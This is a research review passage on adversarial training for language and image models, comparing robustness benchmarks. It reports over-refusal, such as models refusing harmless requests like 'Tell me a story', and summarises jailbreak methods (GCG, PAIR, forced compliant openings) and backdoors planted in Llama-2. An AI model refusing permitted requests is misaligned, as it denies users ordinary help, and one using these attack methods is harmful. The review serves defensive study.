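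As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of copies of one language model trained at several embedding perturbation radii, with each copy tested on harmful requests, harmless requests and general ability. That comparison would settle whether language models show the same limits.

### Refusing harmless requests

Much of a chatbot's loss in clean accuracy comes from refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests in the commanding style of the harmful training data, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5%. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request phrased as a polite question, and harmful requests showed the same pattern. The model had partly learned to refuse a style of writing, much as an image network can learn an incidental cue. After training with CAT, Gemma answered all 40 requests, but Phi-3-mini answered only 65%, down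 from 97.5%. Phi-3-mini answered 90% when trained with CAPO instead.

Standard exams can miss this problem because they usually present questions outside the chat format. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) found that CAT left Llama-3-8B's MMLU score at 64%, but lowered its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 66% to 46%.

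A training method called DeepRefusal comes closest to showing a useful middle range. It randomly disables an internal direction associated with refusal during training, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that disabling the direction too rarely leaves the model undertrained against attacks, while disabling it too often makes the model refuse too much. These results concern how often the perturbation occurs, not how large it is, so they are not evidence for a sweet spot in perturbation size.

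In principle, language models could have a closer counterpart of the image problem. A large enough perturbation could turn the embeddings of a harmful request into those of a harmless one, and the model would still be trained to refuse, just as an image model is trained to answer "frog" for a picture that has become a deer. None of these papers measured how often this happens or at what radius it begins.

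### Attacks unlike those in training

Adversarial training rarely made language models more vulnerable to unseen attacks in Fu and Wang's tests. They tried six text attacks on six models trained only on embedding perturbations. CAT lowered the attack's success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations and raised it from 5.6% to 8.0% in the other.

Casper and colleagues did find some harm. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B that made it produce nonsense in response to certain keywords, then trained it on clean data while perturbing its embeddings or activations. In some configurations this strengthened the backdoors, but random perturbations could do the same, so the adversarial part of the training may not have been the cause.

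Protection against one kind of attack often fails to carry over to others. Fu and colleagues found that training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes reduced the PAIR attack's success rate from 84% to 42%, while training on 50-token suffixes reduced it to 55%. The difference could be chance, but longer suffixes clearly didn't solve the problem. By contrast, a role-play attack's success rate fell from 76% to zero with 20-token training.

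Hu and colleagues used a harder test, in which a second language model generated natural-sounding prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer. DAT is their own method, and MixAT trains on both token and embedding attacks. Here are the success rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 |
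| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 |

CAT and MixAT stop nearly all GCG attacks but few of the generated prompts. DAT does much better because it trains on generated prompts of this kind and perturbs their embeddings, so for DAT this is not an unseen attack. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed at about 40%. Variety evidently mattered a great deal, but the experiments don't allow a comparison with perturbation size, because Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited the training attack only by its number of steps.

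DAT also has a weakness. When Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, forced a DAT-trained model to begin its answer with a few compliant words, it refused far less often. They proved that two models can have the same training loss on fixed example answers even though one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour can vary independently from one opening to another, which a real network's shared weights don't fully allow.

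Stutz and colleagues gave a similar explanation for image models that fail just outside the training radius, but here the boundary is between kinds of opening rather than sizes of change. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried to close this gap by having the attacked model write its own answers and training it, word by word, to match what a copy of the model would write after seeing the unaltered request. The resulting model refused more often than the DAT model at every length of forced opening they tested, but it still refused too many harmless requests.

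### Model size and computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack on several text classification tasks. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. In a spam-detection test, the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate grew more slowly than the computation used for defence, so the attacker had the advantage at every model size studied. The trend across sizes suggests that the defender might gain the advantage with much larger models.

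*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots attack success against the attacker's computation, which gives something like a robustness curve for text. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of attack. These models had ordinary safety training, so the curves don't show how the strength of adversarial training changes the result. The adversarially trained chatbots in the other studies have at most 14 billion weights, and nobody has shown whether a much larger model could be trained at a larger radius without refusing more harmless requests.

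## How should a defence be tested across sizes and kinds of attack?

Researchers usually compare image defences by robust accuracy at one standard radius, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The ranking may not hold at another radius or against another kind of attack, and a high score can also mean that the attack was weak.

### When two curves cross

The robust accuracies in this table, in percent, are invented. They describe two models under L∞ attacks of increasing size.

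| Test radius | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

A is ahead by ten points at 4/255, but B is ahead by five at 8/255. If accuracy falls linearly between the listed radii, the two robustness curves cross at about 6.7/255. Measured curves also cross, as they did in the CIFAR-10 sweep for models trained at small and large radii.

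Scionis and colleagues found that published rankings depend heavily on the test radius. When they moved it away from the customary value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under L2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two under L∞ attacks. They show only one case of defences changing order under L∞ attacks above the customary radius, so most of the L∞ changes in rank presumably happen at smaller radii, where clean accuracy matters more. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) warns that the choice of radius and norm can heavily bias a comparison, and recommends whole robustness curves as the standard tool.

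Plotting a curve of accuracy against perturbation size takes a lot of computation with AutoAttack, because each run measures accuracy at only one radius. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. One version by Scionis and colleagues shrinks the allowed radius after each success and expands it after each failure. The smallest successful sizes across all the images then give the whole curve.

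### Is the robustness real?

One check is to raise the test radius until accuracy reaches zero, though a constant classifier keeps 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any radius. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so if a model still beats guessing there, the attack has failed. Accuracy that stays flat as the radius grows is an earlier warning of the same problem.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found such a curve with DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training. They compared it on 100 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255. The stronger test combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. Accuracies are in percent.

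| Test radius | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, stronger test | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 42.3 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 37.7 | 0.0 |

Under ordinary PGD, the two networks' curves seem to cross, and at a perturbation size of 8/255 the undefended network looks more than twice as robust as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The stronger test removes all of the undefended network's apparent robustness but hardly affects the ResNet-50.

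An attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a large radius may still be weak at a small one, so testers also increase the number of attack steps. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained most of their networks on ten-step attacks and tested them with 200-step attacks. A tester can keep adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

Even then, every attack in the test may miss the same perturbations. Scionis and colleagues score an attack by how close it comes, on each image, to the best result from a large pool of attacks. AutoAttack scored at least 98% on every model under L∞, but as low as 93.7% under L2. Such a score can't reveal perturbations that the whole pool misses.

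The attack must also suit the defence. If thresholds hide the useful gradients, as in the L∞-trained MNIST network, the attacker needs a method that doesn't use gradients. If a model rejects inputs on which it has low confidence, the attacker must look for inputs that it misclassifies with high confidence. If a defence adds random noise, the attack must average over many draws of the noise.

A fixed set of attacks can't account for every defence, so *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public ranking, invites evaluations with attacks adapted to particular models. It also notes that researchers have tested new attacks on the same few Mądry models so often that some attacks may be overfitted to them.

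### Three ways to combine the results

One way to score a model against several attacks is to count an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them, which gives the worst case for each input. Another is to average the model's accuracies against the attacks, and a third is to take the area under the robustness curve for one kind of attack.

The first two can disagree. Suppose the invented models A and B also face an L2 attack and an elastic attack, with these invented figures, in percent.

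| Model | L∞ 8/255 | L2 | Elastic | Average | Withstands all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

A has the higher average, but B withstands all three attacks on more images. The last column is often below the model's lowest accuracy against any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

B is the better choice against a deliberate attacker, who can try all three attacks and use whichever works. The worst case for each input is the right measure against such an attacker, provided the list includes the attacks they would use.

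Accidental changes aren't chosen to make a model fail, so a defence against them is better judged by its average accuracy, weighted by how often each change occurs. The average should also use random changes instead of optimised ones. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 had 55.2% accuracy against random versions of eight attacks, while one trained on L∞ attacks at 8/255 had 40.6%. When the same attacks were optimised, the trained network did better, with 10.0% accuracy compared with 1.6%. Both networks kept roughly three-quarters of their clean accuracy under the random changes, so the trained network did worse there mostly because its clean accuracy was lower.

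The area under the curve suits a defender who knows the kind of attack but not its size. It equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each test image, counting zero for images the model gets wrong without an attack. For the two invented curves, the area is 6.6/255 for A and 7.4/255 for B, so B scores higher. But if the tester stops at 8/255, A scores higher, with 5.4/255 against 4.7/255.

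Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the whole area, divided by the area for an imaginary best model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model in the comparison. They describe the ranking as independent of the radius because nobody has to choose one. However, the ranking gives the same weight to perturbation sizes that no attacker would use as to common ones, and adding a new model can change every score.

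### Calibrated scores for unseen attacks

Averages across different attacks have another problem. An accuracy of 30% is good if training directly against the attack achieves only 35%, and poor if it achieves 90%. Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore calibrated their scores. For each attack *A* and size ε, they took the best accuracy that adversarial training against *A* could reach, and then computed

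$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the model at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best trained accuracy at } \varepsilon_k}$$

Summing over six sizes keeps one unusually weak or strong version of an attack from determining the result. The score for unseen attacks is the average over six kinds: L1, elastic, JPEG, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The last three cover parts of the image with patterns that the attacker optimises.

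The tests used ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. During training, the attack's size varied at random from zero to the training radius. Clean accuracy is in percent, and the other two columns are calibrated scores.

| L∞ training radius | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
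| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The score for unseen attacks peaks at a training radius of 4/255 to 8/255, while the L∞ score keeps rising until 16/255. Someone who tested only L∞ attacks would choose too large a radius. Between 8/255 and 32/255, the unseen-attack score falls by a quarter and clean accuracy by a ninth, so the general loss of accuracy explains only part of the decline. Even at 32/255, the unseen-attack score is more than twice that of the undefended network.

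L2 training did better, with a best score of 50.7, and the score barely changed when the largest L2 radius doubled. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation and scored 50.9.

The 2023 revision by Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the calibrated score with a plain average over eight attacks, each at a preset size. On the full ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 1.6% without adversarial training, and 6.4%, 7.9% and 10.0% after L∞ training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The revision included no larger training radius, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier decline.

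DINOv2 scored highest, at 27.7%, despite having no adversarial training. This score may also be too high, because all the benchmark's attacks use PGD to optimise their patterns, and ordinary PGD had badly overestimated this network's L∞ robustness.

### Nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and small movements of pixels, at 20 strengths each. They too divided each accuracy by that of a network, here a ResNet18, trained on exactly the same attack. They ranked the models by the average of these ratios over all 180 attacks, and separately by the lowest ratio.

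Training on one norm at one radius can give good average robustness. A model trained only on L2 attacks of radius 0.5, with a million generated images, had the second-highest average score, 65.4, behind 67.8 for a model trained on three norms. But the best worst-case score was only 3.3, and the three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average. Elastic attacks and pixel movements were generally the hardest to withstand.

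In separate experiments on networks trained against a perceptual measure of image change, extra data raised the average score but had little effect on the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to elastic attacks declined.

A constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, would rank first by worst-case score. It is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so its lowest ratio would be at least 10, three times the best real score. Evaluations therefore need to report the worst-case score alongside clean accuracy or the average score.

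The benchmark also reports a stability score, meant to show whether accuracy drops suddenly between attacks of similar difficulty. It divides the difference in the model's accuracy between two attacks by their difference in difficulty, and takes the largest result. If two attacks differ by 0.01 points in difficulty and the model's accuracy differs by 20 points, the result is 2,000. Scores on the leaderboard range from under 2 to over 5,000, and near-ties in difficulty may explain some of the largest.

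### Twenty-three perturbations, one training radius

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers more models but fewer perturbation sizes. It adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets, including aircraft types, flowers and satellite images, with two training losses and three amounts of fine-tuning. All the adversarial training used L∞ perturbations of 4/255.

Twelve of the 23 kinds of perturbation in the tests are the same four AutoAttack attacks, each run in three norms, so the tests are less varied than they appear. The other eleven are accidental changes such as blur and snow. The study reports five accuracies for each model: on clean inputs, on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on accidental changes. The L∞ test uses the same radius as training, so it doesn't test the models on an unseen perturbation.

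The best models did well across the tests. On two of the six datasets, the top model had over 80% accuracy in all five. Model rankings also tended to be similar from one test to another, with an average correlation of about 0.8. However, that average uses the absolute value of each correlation, so opposite rankings would count as agreement. A large convolutional network trained with TRADES did best overall.

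Awarding points for rank in each test puts a different model in second place than adding up the accuracies does. Two versions of the same network got 2,127 and 2,116 points, but their total accuracies were 18.74 and 18.87. Since the study used one training radius and one test radius per norm, it can't show whether another training radius would transfer better or whether the accuracy curves cross as the test radius changes.

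### Do very large perturbations count?

A lead at a very large radius may mean little if no real attacker would use such a perturbation or if it destroys the image. In the invented example, B has the larger total area only because of its accuracy beyond 12/255. If perturbations that large change what the image shows, the extra area should not count in B's favour.

Visible perturbations can still be realistic. Kang, Sun and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers. The advertisers need people to recognise the ads, but it doesn't matter whether people notice the alterations.

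An attacked image should still be one that people label correctly, and a tester can measure whether they do. Kaufmann and colleagues showed people images attacked at the middle sizes in their benchmark. By majority vote, people labelled 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean images. Models' low scores at those sizes are therefore mostly real failures. People did worst on an attack that greys the image and shifts its colours in bars, labelling only 80.2% correctly.

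A sensible upper limit for the area or the average is the perturbation size at which people's answers begin to change, found separately for each dataset and attack. Larger perturbations are still useful for checking that the attack works, but accuracy on them shouldn't affect the ranking.

### Planted training examples

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose a test for weak spots within the usual radius. They give a small share of the training images a wrong label and then train the defence as usual. They then attack each image whose wrong label the model has learned, trying to restore the original label at L∞ sizes from 1/255 to 8/255.

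The test used CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images relabelled. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images. All figures are in percent.

| Training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Wrong labels learned | Original answer restored at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.3 | 67.4 | 91.1 |
| MART | 52.7 | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 98.0 | 64.3 |

With PGD training, an attack of only 4/255 restored 61% of the learned examples. Jung and Szyller conclude that defences with similar robust accuracy can have very different weak points.

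The planted images, however, have labels that contradict those of similar images, and the attack succeeds by making the model give the right answer. A high rate may show only that the model learned the wrong label in a small region around the image, which isn't obviously a fault. The three methods also learned different shares of the wrong labels, so the last column compares different sets of images. The audit doesn't test radii above 8/255, and it can't replace a robustness curve measured on ordinary images.
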